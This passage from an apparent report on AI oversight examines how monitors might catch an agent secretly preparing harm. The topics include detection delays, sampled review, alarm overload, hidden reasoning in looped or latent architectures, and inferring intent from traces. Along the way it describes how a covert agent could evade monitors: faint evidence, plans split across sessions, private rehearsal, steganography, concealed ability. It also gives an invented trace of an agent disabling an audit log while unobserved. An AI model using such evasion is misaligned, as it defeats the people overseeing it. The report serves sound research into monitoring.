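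A million reasoning steps take less than twelve days at this speed, so the overseers would probably want false alarms to be rarer. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, raising γ a thousandfold adds only about 690 reasoning steps. For the monitor that sees only actions, the same change adds about 14 actions, almost three times as many as the agent takes in total.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Itkin estimated that each token carried about 3.5 nats of information, so with γ = 100 the best possible detector would need about 1.3 tokens. The better detectors in the experiment caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. With the misses taken into account, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The gap arose mainly because the detector's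 score used less than a quarter of the available information.

Nobody knows whether a monitor looking for hidden plans would fall short by as much. If it took ten times as long as the formula predicts, it would need about 14,000 reasoning steps, which the agent would take four hours to write. That could still be early enough to stop a plan that takes a day. But a monitor that needed to see 280 actions couldn't catch an agent that takes only five.

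### An agent that keeps the evidence faint

Lorden's formula assumes that observations are independent, that the change happens once and lasts, and that the monitor knows the probability distributions before and after the change. It is also an approximation for large γ. When each observation carries little information, the formula can overstate the delay, and a closer approximation gives about 800 steps instead of 1,400.

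Reasoning steps are not independent. Neighbouring steps usually concern the same subject, so ten odd steps in a row may be little more informative than one. Developers also have few examples of real plotting agents to estimate the second distribution from. And if training gave an agent its harmful aims, there may be no change to detect. The overseers would have to compare it with other agents they believe to be honest, and those agents may have the same fault.

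The agent may also try to resemble an honest one. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) studied an adversary that knows γ. The fewer false alarms the overseers tolerate, the closer the adversary stays to normal behaviour, which drives D towards zero. The paper calls the adversary covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to log γ.

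For example, with γ = 1,000,000 and D = 0.000001, the closer approximation gives a delay of about 460,000 observations. Lorden's formula gives 13.8 million, which cannot be right because the monitor would raise a false alarm long before then. Even within 460,000 observations, an honest agent would have roughly a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm, so the alarm would be weak evidence of a plan.

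Ramtin and colleagues measure the damage before detection as the delay multiplied by a quantity that grows with the size of the change in behaviour. An adversary that does harm gradually therefore has to do less harm per step to stay hidden. For an agent preparing one decisive action, staying hidden only delays the action, because nearly all the harm comes at the end.

An agent can reduce the total evidence a plan produces by spreading the work over more steps. Suppose the plan requires a fixed amount of secret work, which slightly raises a noisy measurement such as the computing power used per step. If the noise is normally distributed, D, the average evidence per step, is proportional to the square of the rise. Spreading the work over ten times as many steps cuts the rise to a tenth and D to a hundredth, so the whole plan produces a tenth of the evidence.

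This strategy works only if the agent knows roughly what the monitor measures. The agent cannot spread out a step that is suspicious in itself, such as copying a password. It must also keep producing convincing ordinary work for longer than a hasty agent would.

### Checking one session in ten

So far, the monitor has examined every observation. Many overseers instead check a random sample of sessions, where a session is one run of an agent on a task. If they check a share s of sessions, and k sessions would each reveal the plan to anyone who read them, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

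Checking 10% of sessions catches a plan 27% of the time if 3 sessions reveal it, and 99.5% of the time if 50 do. At the 5% rate of OpenAI's random second look, the chance of catching a plan that the company's probes missed would be 14% over 3 such sessions and 92% over 50, if the second look always recognised the plan.

Overseers who read a 10% sample of sessions will, on average, first see evidence of a plan in the tenth session that reveals it. This may be early enough for a plan that needs 50 sessions, but an agent that needs only three will usually have acted by then. If the monitor recognises the plan in only half of the revealing sessions it reads, a 10% sample detects it no sooner than a 5% sample would with a perfect monitor.

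An agent can also split its plan into parts that each look harmless. If overseers must read two particular sessions together to recognise the plan, a 10% sample will include both only 1% of the time. The safety case for the fictional robot maker therefore includes a control that analyses the coding agent's whole history of changes. The proposed test of this control uses attacks spread over two to five changes and counts how many changes pass before detection. According to the safety case, the control has no standard precedent, so its initial targets would have to come from first principles.

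### Ten thousand alarms a day

Checking every session avoids the gaps in a sample but produces more false alarms. A monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate that checks ten million sessions a day will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, a full day's work for about 210 people.

If ten of the day's sessions belonged to a harmful plan and the monitor flagged nine of them, only about one in 1,100 of these alarms would be real. People who overlook how rare harmful cases are will expect a much higher share, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

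*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. In one example, a small computer installation records 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If its alarm system produces 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of the alarms can be real. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm system even when half of its alarms are real.

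A backlog of alarms also uses up the detection window. If reviewers can handle 1,000 alarms a day and 10,000 arrive, after ten days they have 90,000 waiting, which would take three months to review. Even if the monitor flags the plan in time, the reviewers will probably reach the alarm too late.

A second monitor could shorten the queue of alarms. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, people would review about 108 alarms a day, eight of them real. The second monitor would help less if both ran on similar models, because a disguise that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

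OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents produced far fewer alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the monitor examined tens of millions of coding runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. People can review seven alerts a day carefully, but the low count does not show how many plans the monitor missed. The monitor also checked actions after agents had taken them, though OpenAI hoped eventually to make it fast enough to check them beforehand.

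### Do real plans need feedback?

One argument for optimism is that ambitious plans rarely work as first written. An agent needs to test its assumptions, acquire resources and correct its mistakes, and each of these gives overseers something to notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model of the world may fail or make things worse. Acquiring resources also takes time and may provoke a response. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI operating outside human control on a global scale would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. It would be hard to obtain all of these without generating bills and network traffic or raising questions from suppliers.

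The opposing argument is that simulation and private rehearsal can replace some of this feedback. An agent that wants to attack a widely used program can download a copy and attack it a thousand times before it approaches the real target. If the agent rehearses in a test environment its developer provided, the rehearsals may look like ordinary software development. It can also learn about its target while doing legitimate work, without additional risk.

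Suppose an agent's plan depends on ten guesses, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the agent checks none of them, it succeeds 35% of the time. Suppose also that checking a guess, and correcting the plan if necessary, raises the chance that it is right to 99%, but that each check in the real world carries a 5% risk of discovery. If the agent checks all ten guesses in the real world, it succeeds 54% of the time, and its overseers catch it during preparation 40% of the time. If it can check six of them just as well in a private simulation and only the other four in the real world, it succeeds 74% of the time, and they catch it 19% of the time.

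Simulated checks are rarely this reliable, because their accuracy depends on the information used to build the simulation. An agent may have an exact copy of a program without knowing how a particular company has configured it, which activities the company monitors or how its staff would react to an alarm. The PocketOS agent made its mistake because it had not checked a detail of this kind: how Railway's storage worked across different environments. An agent with a hidden plan would have to investigate such details on the real system or risk getting them wrong. Its questions about them may be the earliest visible sign of the plan.

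How much feedback a plan needs also depends on its aim. Deleting a database takes one working login, whereas running data centres against their owners' wishes would require a continuing supply of power, equipment and repairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that a brief action can have lasting consequences without a long sequence of steps. The argument from feedback is fairly strong for plans to seize and keep control or to build something physical. It is much weaker for plans to sabotage software, because an agent may be able to rehearse almost everything in private, and its own reasoning may be the longest record of its preparation.

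## Whether long planning must leave readable text

An agent that plans in private may still have to write down its reasoning. How much it has to write depends on how many steps of reasoning the model can do between one written token and the next. Ordinary models can do only a limited number of steps in a row without writing, so a long and difficult plan should produce a long text. Some newer designs loosen this limit, and models are also getting better at using the steps available to them between tokens.

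### Why a transformer has to write

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. A transformer chooses each token by passing the text so far through the stack once, from the bottom layer to the top. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for the current token and earlier ones, but it cannot pass anything back down. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the text it processes next.

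This restricts serial reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the step before. Suppose a task has 1,000 such steps and a single pass through the stack can do at most 50. The model needs at least 20 passes, so it has to write down its progress at least 19 times before it can answer. A wider network could do more calculations in parallel, but it would still have to do these steps in order.

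Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on any sufficiently difficult task, and that people can, by default, understand what it writes there. The need for working memory follows from the structure of the network, but readability depends on training, because a model that has learned from human writing tends to use words as people do. A model that gave ordinary words private meanings would still have to write a great deal, but people reading the text would not understand it.

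*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) supports the first claim with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The result concerns planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose effects are partly random. If some widely believed conjectures hold, this kind of planning requires a long chain of steps, however many calculations run in parallel. The result applies to the problem in general, and a particular planning problem may be much easier.

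### A need to write and a habit of writing

Models may also write out reasoning when they don't have to, such as the steps of a simple sum they could do in a single pass. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. Models caught cheating have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, but nobody knows how many of them needed to reason in writing.

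If a plan is too hard to work out without writing, an overseer who finds no sign of it in the agent's text has some evidence that the agent has no such plan. That evidence is much less conclusive if the agent writes only from habit, because training that rewards shorter reasoning may weaken the habit, and so may the agent's discovery that someone reads its text.

If a model needs to write out its reasoning to carry out a certain harmful task, a developer could use that fact in a two-part safety case. The first part would show that the model cannot carry out the task without a chain of thought, and the second would show that a monitor catches the model when it uses one. Both parts have to hold for the same task, and the developer would need to repeat the first for every new model.

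It is an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as an AI secretly copying itself to another server. Other harms need almost no reasoning, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a company's database with a single request.

Even when a plan is difficult, its incriminating part may be easy. An agent that looks for security flaws in a company's network may write 200 pages of legitimate analysis and then decide to exploit a flaw for itself, without ever writing down that intent. An agent that writes advertisements would have to work out the intrusion in its chain of thought, where the subject would stand out. Overseers can therefore rely on the necessity argument most when a harmful plan requires different work from the agent's ordinary job.

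A model may also recall a plan that it did not work out itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that a model that cannot reason far without text could learn skills by training on the outputs of a model that can. Redwood is especially worried about steganography, which is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text.

### Counting the steps between readable words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how far a network can think without writing by treating it as a circuit, a wiring diagram of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output, so operations that run side by side add nothing to it. Counting the network's layers would be a poor measure, since people disagree about what a layer is and some layers do more than others.

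Different circuits can compute the same function f, so the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C).

The minimum covers only circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters in the network (the values that training adjusts). Without this limit, an impossibly large table listing the right output for every input would count as a circuit and could make a network that reasons at length look shallow.

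Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by marking the points in a computation that people can read, such as written tokens, and taking the greatest depth of any stretch between them. In a standard transformer, each token ends one stretch and starts another. A model that writes a million tokens therefore does an enormous amount of serial computation, but no opaque stretch is deeper than one forward pass.

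Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Every unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the products. The hidden units then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

- The first hidden layer has only one input to deal with, so it needs one multiplication and one ReLU, a depth of 2.
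- The second needs one multiplication, two steps of addition and one ReLU, a depth of 4.
- The output needs one multiplication and two steps of addition, a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
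| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound. A standard transformer can therefore be much larger and process much longer texts without gaining much capacity for unwritten serial reasoning.

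### Designs that think without writing

Other architectures remove the readable stopping points. A recurrent network passes a hidden state, a list of numbers that people cannot read directly, from each token to the next. In continuous latent reasoning, which Meta's experimental COCONUT uses, the model feeds its final hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of writing a word at the end of a pass.

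The table applies the growth rates Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived to an invented network with L = 50 layers and hidden states of D = 4,096 numbers. It leaves out constant factors, so only the comparison between rows matters. For latent reasoning, it assumes nearly all tokens are reasoning steps.

| Design | Depth grows with | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) | 1,450 | 1,600 |
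| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L T (log T + log D) | 145 million | 1.6 billion |
| Unreadable lasting memory | no bound in L, T and D | – | – |

Memory has no such limit because an agent can read a stored hidden state, work on it and store the result for next time. It can repeat this for as long as it is in use, extending the chain of hidden computation each time. The agent could then carry a plan from one task to the next without leaving readable notes.

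The figures for latent reasoning assume that nobody can interpret the hidden states, and those for recurrent networks are too pessimistic for some designs. Redwood Research points out that Mamba, a recurrent architecture, has a mathematically equivalent form that does most of its computation in parallel. In that form, its depth is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's.

Looped transformers lie between the standard design and full latent reasoning. They pass each token through some or all of their layers several times before writing anything. Running the whole stack k times ordinarily multiplies the depth by k, so two passes through a 60-layer stack are about as deep as one pass through a 120-layer stack. A looped model is therefore not necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, but its developer can easily make it deeper by adding passes.

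More depth also leaves less text for a monitor to read. The statistical monitor described earlier needed about 1,400 reasoning steps to raise an alarm. If a plan takes 5,000 written steps on an ordinary transformer, a model that does ten times as much computation between steps might write only 500. The monitor would then miss the plan unless each written step revealed more about it.

### Why depth does not measure planning

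The Gemma figures show only that a circuit of a certain depth is enough to compute what the model computes. A shallower circuit may exist, and the result depends on which operations count as one step. Redwood Research allows any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and also packs and merges operations where it can. For Gemma 3 1B it counts 22 layers of depth 73, four of depth 79 and 32 steps for producing the token:

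22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

This is less than half the figure of 4,490 for the same model, so only depths calculated in the same way are comparable.

Some of the steps counted toward a model's depth are useless for thinking. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, or 12,200 in all, but the procedure has no learned parameters and cannot hold a plan. Redwood Research treats the model's high depth score as a flaw in the measure.

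Depth can also understate how much a model does, because training may teach one network to fit much more reasoning into a pass than another of equal depth. A low bound on depth rules out very long unwritten calculations, but it does not establish which plans are short enough to fit.

Redwood Research's more specific version of opaque serial depth counts a token as readable only if the model first learned it from material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers may not add new symbols without human meanings, or train the model to use existing words as a code for its hidden states. Anyone who knows the design and the training recipe can apply these rules before training begins, when the design is still easy to change.

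However, the measure does not account for what happens to the text during ordinary training, so a model's depth by this definition stays low even if its chain of thought drifts into gibberish. One way to look for hidden meanings is to reword the reasoning as the model writes it and see whether the model still performs as well. If it does, it probably does not depend on a private code. But Redwood Research notes that this test might fail to prevent harm if a model used such a code only on rare, high-stakes occasions, which is the pattern of an agent that acts rarely but decisively.

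### A leak from one token to the next

Limiting the number of loops in a looped model may not limit its depth. A transformer saves intermediate results for every token in a cache so that it can look them up later instead of recomputing them. In a standard transformer, these lookups never carry a result from a higher layer to a lower one. In a looped model, they can if different loops share the same space in the cache.

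Suppose a model runs ten rounds of computation for each token, but its cache has only five places per token. Round six then overwrites what round one saved. When the model begins the next token, its first round reads the previous token's round-six result instead of its round-one result. Information has moved from a late round to an early one without being written as text.

The path can keep growing this way by about five rounds per token. After 1,000 tokens it may be about 5,000 rounds long, even though no token received more than ten. The model would still have to write tokens to extend the computation, but they could be meaningless filler. The 2025 paper on Huginn, an experimental looped model, describes a cache of this kind and notes that it makes the computation deeper than the number of rounds suggests.

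The definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues still covers this case because it measures the longest unreadable path. However, the shortcut of multiplying the depth of one round by the number of rounds fails here. The argument also shows only that such a path exists. A model would have to learn to use it, and training might or might not encourage that.

### What models can do without writing

Direct tests of unwritten reasoning avoid some of these problems. In one test, a model reads a list of simple operations on four variables, such as subtracting one variable from another, and gives only the final value of one variable. The operations build on each other, so the obvious way to find the answer is to work through them in order. Measured by the list length at which a model answers correctly half the time, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could handle lists about four times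 as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4.

Part of this lead came from shortcuts that let Astra predict an answer without doing every step. On harder versions of the test that removed the most obvious shortcuts, all the models did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The test shows that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down, but because mental arithmetic is very different from planning an intrusion, it doesn't show which harmful plans they could work out this way.

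Such measurements depend on how hard a model tries. Redwood Research warns that a model may not do its best when a tester forbids it to write, or may conceal its ability on purpose. Extra training for the test can bring out more of the model's existing ability, but it may also teach the model a new one. To show that a model cannot plan without writing, a developer therefore has to rule out poor effort as the cause of its failures.

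OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This inference applies the necessity argument that if a model does not hide its thoughts inside the text, it can conceal only what it can work out without text. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on how thorough the search for hidden messages was, and it becomes less reassuring as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

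### What changed in Astra

The cause of Astra's decline is disputed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the design as recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that chain-of-thought monitoring may become harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI also denies that recurrent depth or direct pressure on the chain of thought caused the decline, which it attributes to greater capability.

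Pachocki has also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This seems to rule out an enormous increase, but Redwood Research points out that GPT-4 may be the wrong comparison. If OpenAI's later models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Pachocki also did not specify whether the figure refers to one token or a whole run, and a shared cache would make those two numbers very different.

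In November, OpenAI published a broader study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examines two indirect signs of lower monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better text prediction before any further training. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

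OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent. The study partly supports both sides of the dispute. Architecture can matter, as the critics suspected, but unwritten reasoning would still improve with better base models even if a developer never changed its architecture. Neither finding shows how much looping contributed to Astra.

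### Whether developers should avoid opaque designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still read models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest more mildly that a developer might consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and explain its decision publicly if it deploys the model. In law and policy, O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

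The main reason to avoid these designs is that nothing yet replaces readable text. Researchers at Google DeepMind have found that they can often interpret the hidden states of DiffusionGemma, an experimental model. Redwood Research values such work but doubts that it can fully replace reading the chain of thought, and expects it to become less effective as models grow. Models that reason at length in hidden states may also come to think in less human ways, which would make those states harder to interpret.

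However, a company that avoids these designs may fall behind one that uses them if they give better results for the same computing power. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, has warned against a race toward AI that cannot be monitored. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. A shared limit would ease the competitive pressure, but companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

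Avoiding designs that add depth would also not be enough to preserve monitorability, given what OpenAI found about better base models. This weakens the case for banning all such designs, but some are still less acceptable than others. Redwood Research estimates that at the recent pace of growth, the depth of ordinary transformers would double every three to four years. Running a model's whole stack of layers twice would double the depth immediately, while 1,000 steps of COCONUT-style latent reasoning would multiply it by 1,000. The case against that much latent reasoning is much stronger, because it could let a model work out most of a long plan without writing any of it. For modest looping, a developer would need to test how much more the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

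Outsiders can help judge this only if they know something about the design. Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose the depth of their models, ideally as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model, which would reveal little else about a secret architecture. The 2025 paper asked for reports on monitorability, and The Next Web reports that the EU's code of practice already calls for filing them with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI.

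Redwood Research says that if companies adopt deeply recurrent models anyway, they should still avoid building groups of agents that communicate through hidden states. Developing the first deeply recurrent model may take a lot of research, but connecting many copies of it could then be easy. Overseers could no longer read the agents' reasoning or their messages to each other, so a group could prepare a plan together and leave little readable text before it acted.

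## Telling an intention from an option considered

Even a complete and readable record of an agent's reasoning may not show whether the agent means to do harm. An agent that tests a company's security has to think about how someone could break in, and a careful agent may write down a harmful shortcut and then reject it. A monitor that raised an alarm at every harmful idea would constantly flag such agents, so anyone who reads a planning trace needs to distinguish an intention from an option the agent merely considered.

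### What an intention does in a plan

One traditional view explains an intention as a desire combined with a belief. For example, someone who raises an arm to stop a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that this view leaves out intentions for the future, which he treated as elements of partial plans that people fill in over time. People need such plans because they don't always have time to deliberate at the moment of action, and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

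Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will go and raises the question of how to get to the airport. Together with his plan to meet a friend that afternoon, it rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves a choice between a cab and a bus. He will not normally reconsider flying home unless something relevant changes. Bratman calls this resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention". An option he was only considering would not settle whether to go, constrain his other plans or resist reconsideration in this way.

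The theory suits long preparation because an agent cannot work out the tenth step of a plan while the first nine are still undecided. It also defines an intention by its role in planning, so a reader can look for that role in a text without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

| What to look for | Option only considered | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take the step | The agent is still weighing it or has rejected it | The agent treats the question as settled |
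| Later reasoning | Nothing depends on the step | The agent works out how and when to take it |
| Other options | The agent judges them on their merits | The agent drops those that conflict with the step |
| Obstacles | The agent moves on to something else | The agent looks for a way round |

Suppose an agent has to copy a customer database to a new server by Friday. An audit log, which records everyone who reads the data, is slowing it down. Here is an invented trace:

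> Switching off the audit log would save three hours, but it would hide who had read the customer data, including whether I had. I won't switch it off. Smaller batches should finish by Thursday with the log on. I'll choose a batch size next.

And here is another:

> With the log off, the copy takes three hours. Dana checks the log at nine, so start at ten. Smaller batches would keep the log running, so they don't help. The switch needs an administrator login, and there is one in the deployment script. If Dana is still online at ten, wait until eleven.

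The agent that rejects the harmful step uses more alarming language because it writes openly about hiding its access. The other agent never says it will switch off the log, but all its later reasoning assumes it will. It picks a time, finds a login, drops the batches because they conflict with the step, and waits when it sees a possible obstacle. A monitor that searched for suspicious phrases might flag the wrong agent.

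A simple test is to cross out the harmful step and see whether the rest of the plan still makes sense. The plan to use smaller batches still works without that step, but in the other trace, the login and the ten o'clock start no longer have a purpose.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead a reader about what it intends. The agent may reject a step in writing and take it anyway, so the reader has to compare the text with what the agent does later. It may also work out a bad option in detail only to compare it with other options, or because its user asked for a simulated attack.

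Persistence is not a sign of bad aims either. Bratman describes arriving at a theatre and finding that the tickets cost more than expected. It can be reasonable to go in anyway, because rethinking the evening takes time and effort. An agent may likewise do harm by sticking to a plan that made sense when the agent formed it. An AI can often rethink a plan with little effort, so it may reconsider more readily than a person would, which would make its intentions harder to recognise by their stability.

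### Working backwards from steps to goals

If an agent's text is missing or untrustworthy, overseers can try to infer its goal from its actions. This is called goal recognition, or inverse planning, because it reverses the usual process of finding steps that reach a goal. Overseers start with the steps the agent took and work out which goal would make them a sensible choice.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), turned this into a calculation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal G after observing steps O is

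P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) × P(G),

where P(G) is the goal's probability beforehand. To estimate P(O | G), a planning program finds the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed steps and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the cost of the plan with the steps minus the cost of the plan without them, then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

The constant β represents how strongly the agent prefers plans that take less effort. A goal becomes more probable if the observed steps save effort in reaching it, and less probable if they waste effort.

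Suppose an agent obtains an administrator login, and overseers consider two possible goals. For routine maintenance, the lowest-cost plan costs 9 with the login and 6 without it, so Δ = 3. For stealing customer records, it costs 7 with the login and 9 without it, so Δ = −2. With β = 1, the probability of obtaining the login is about 5% for an agent doing maintenance and 88% for an agent trying to steal records. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent is trying to steal records is 95% once it has obtained the login. If one agent in 1,000 has that goal, the probability is less than 2%.

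The result also depends on how strongly the agent avoids wasted effort. With β = 0.2, the 95% falls to 63%. This matters for AI agents because an extra search or file access takes them very little effort, and an honest agent that explores widely will take many unnecessary steps.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on simulated computer intrusions with about 15 possible goals, such as stealing information or vandalising servers. Given only 10% of the attacker's actions, the method always ranked the true goal first, though on average nearly two goals tied for that place. Given half the actions, only the true goal ranked first. However, the researchers sampled these actions from the whole plan, so some may have come from late in the attack, whereas an overseer trying to prevent an attack has only the early actions.

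The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and requires a list of possible goals. It cannot identify a goal missing from the list. Overseers usually know what task they gave the agent, though, so they can calculate how wasteful its steps are for that task even if they cannot guess what other goal it might have.

### How long two plans can look alike

No method can tell two goals apart while the agent's steps fit both equally well. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) therefore examines the agent's environment. Its measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the most steps an agent can take before revealing its goal.

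For example, an agent that backs up a database and an agent that steals it may both log in, find the database, study its structure, request access, copy the records and compress them. The first then sends the file to the company's archive and checks that it arrived. The second connects to an outside server and uploads the file. The two eight-step plans share their first six steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is six and overseers have two steps of warning. If the monitor sees each step only after the agent has taken it, the seventh step reveals the theft and only the eighth can still be blocked.

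The company could give backups a separate account that can write only to the archive. A thief taking the shortest route must then log in with a different account, so the plans diverge at the first step and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to zero. The backup takes no more steps than before, as Keren and colleagues require of their redesigns.

Their example is an airport hall where passengers walk from one entrance to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right. One well-placed barrier makes passengers turn at once without lengthening anyone's shortest route.

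This works only if passengers take a shortest route. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, also considered passengers willing to walk up to two extra steps. The worst-case distinctiveness then rises from four to six. The single barrier no longer helps, but three barriers reduce the distinctiveness to zero. An agent that wants to hide its goal can deliberately use such slack to start along the shortest route to a different goal, and the more time and effort it can spare, the longer it can keep up the pretence. The database thief, for example, could log in with the backup account, behave normally for a while, and switch accounts later.

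Gaps in observation cause a similar problem. If sensors cover only part of the hall, a passenger can take a step unseen even with the single barrier in place, until the airport adds another sensor. An agent that rehearses in private may take thousands of unseen steps.

*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the measure to agents that plan poorly in predictable ways, such as by undervaluing later rewards. This requires a model of the particular agent's behavior, which overseers may lack if the agent has acted only a few times.

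### Measuring how far an agent steers towards harm

After an incident, investigators may want to know whether the agent was trying to bring about the harm or merely failed to prevent it. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, proposes a way to measure the evidence. It compares the agent with the best and worst possible ways of reaching the outcome. From a given situation, let P_max be the highest probability of the outcome that any permitted way of acting could produce, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the probability produced by the agent's own way of acting. The intention quotient is

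(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If the agent could have made a collision anywhere from 10% to 90% likely, and its driving made one 70% likely, its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The denominator, 0.8, is the agent's agency, or how much its choices could affect the outcome. When agency is low, a high quotient is weak evidence of intention, because the agent could hardly have changed what happened.

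Cano Córdoba demonstrates this with a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's intention quotient over the whole incident was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. He then varied the circumstances, for example by drying the road or removing the truck. Over 21 versions of the incident, the quotient rose to 0.84 and agency to 0.50, which met the thresholds he had chosen for evidence of intent. This result was correct, because he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A cautious driver scored 0.14, while a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, and its result was still inconclusive after 100 versions.

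The thesis also defines commitment, and its definition resembles Bratman's stability. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high while the outcome is possible but not yet assured.

This method is appealing for an agent that acts rarely because investigators can learn from situations that never occurred. But they need an accurate model of the environment and a way to find out what the agent would do in each variation. The agent must also find the variations convincing, as with staged opportunities.

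The quotient also ignores what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 on speed-limit signs as 80. The car appears to speed on purpose in 30 zones, although it is trying to obey the signs. An agent's chain of thought could reveal such a mistake, so investigators should read it alongside the numbers where they can.

### Foreseeing harm from half a plan

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether people and AI models can recognise a harmful plan before the harmful act. It contains 1,000 pairs of trajectories, or step-by-step accounts of someone carrying out a task in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics or daily life. In each pair, the person acts ethically in one trajectory and pursues a hidden objective in the other. The researchers cut each unethical trajectory just before its first openly unethical step. In one example, a university publishes its admission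 criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the university to favour candidates with ties to particular staff.

The main score, F1, combines the share of harmful cases a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that calls every case harmful scores 0.667 on this test.

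| Judge | F1 with all the steps before the harmful act |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe on Llama3.3-70B | 0.774 |
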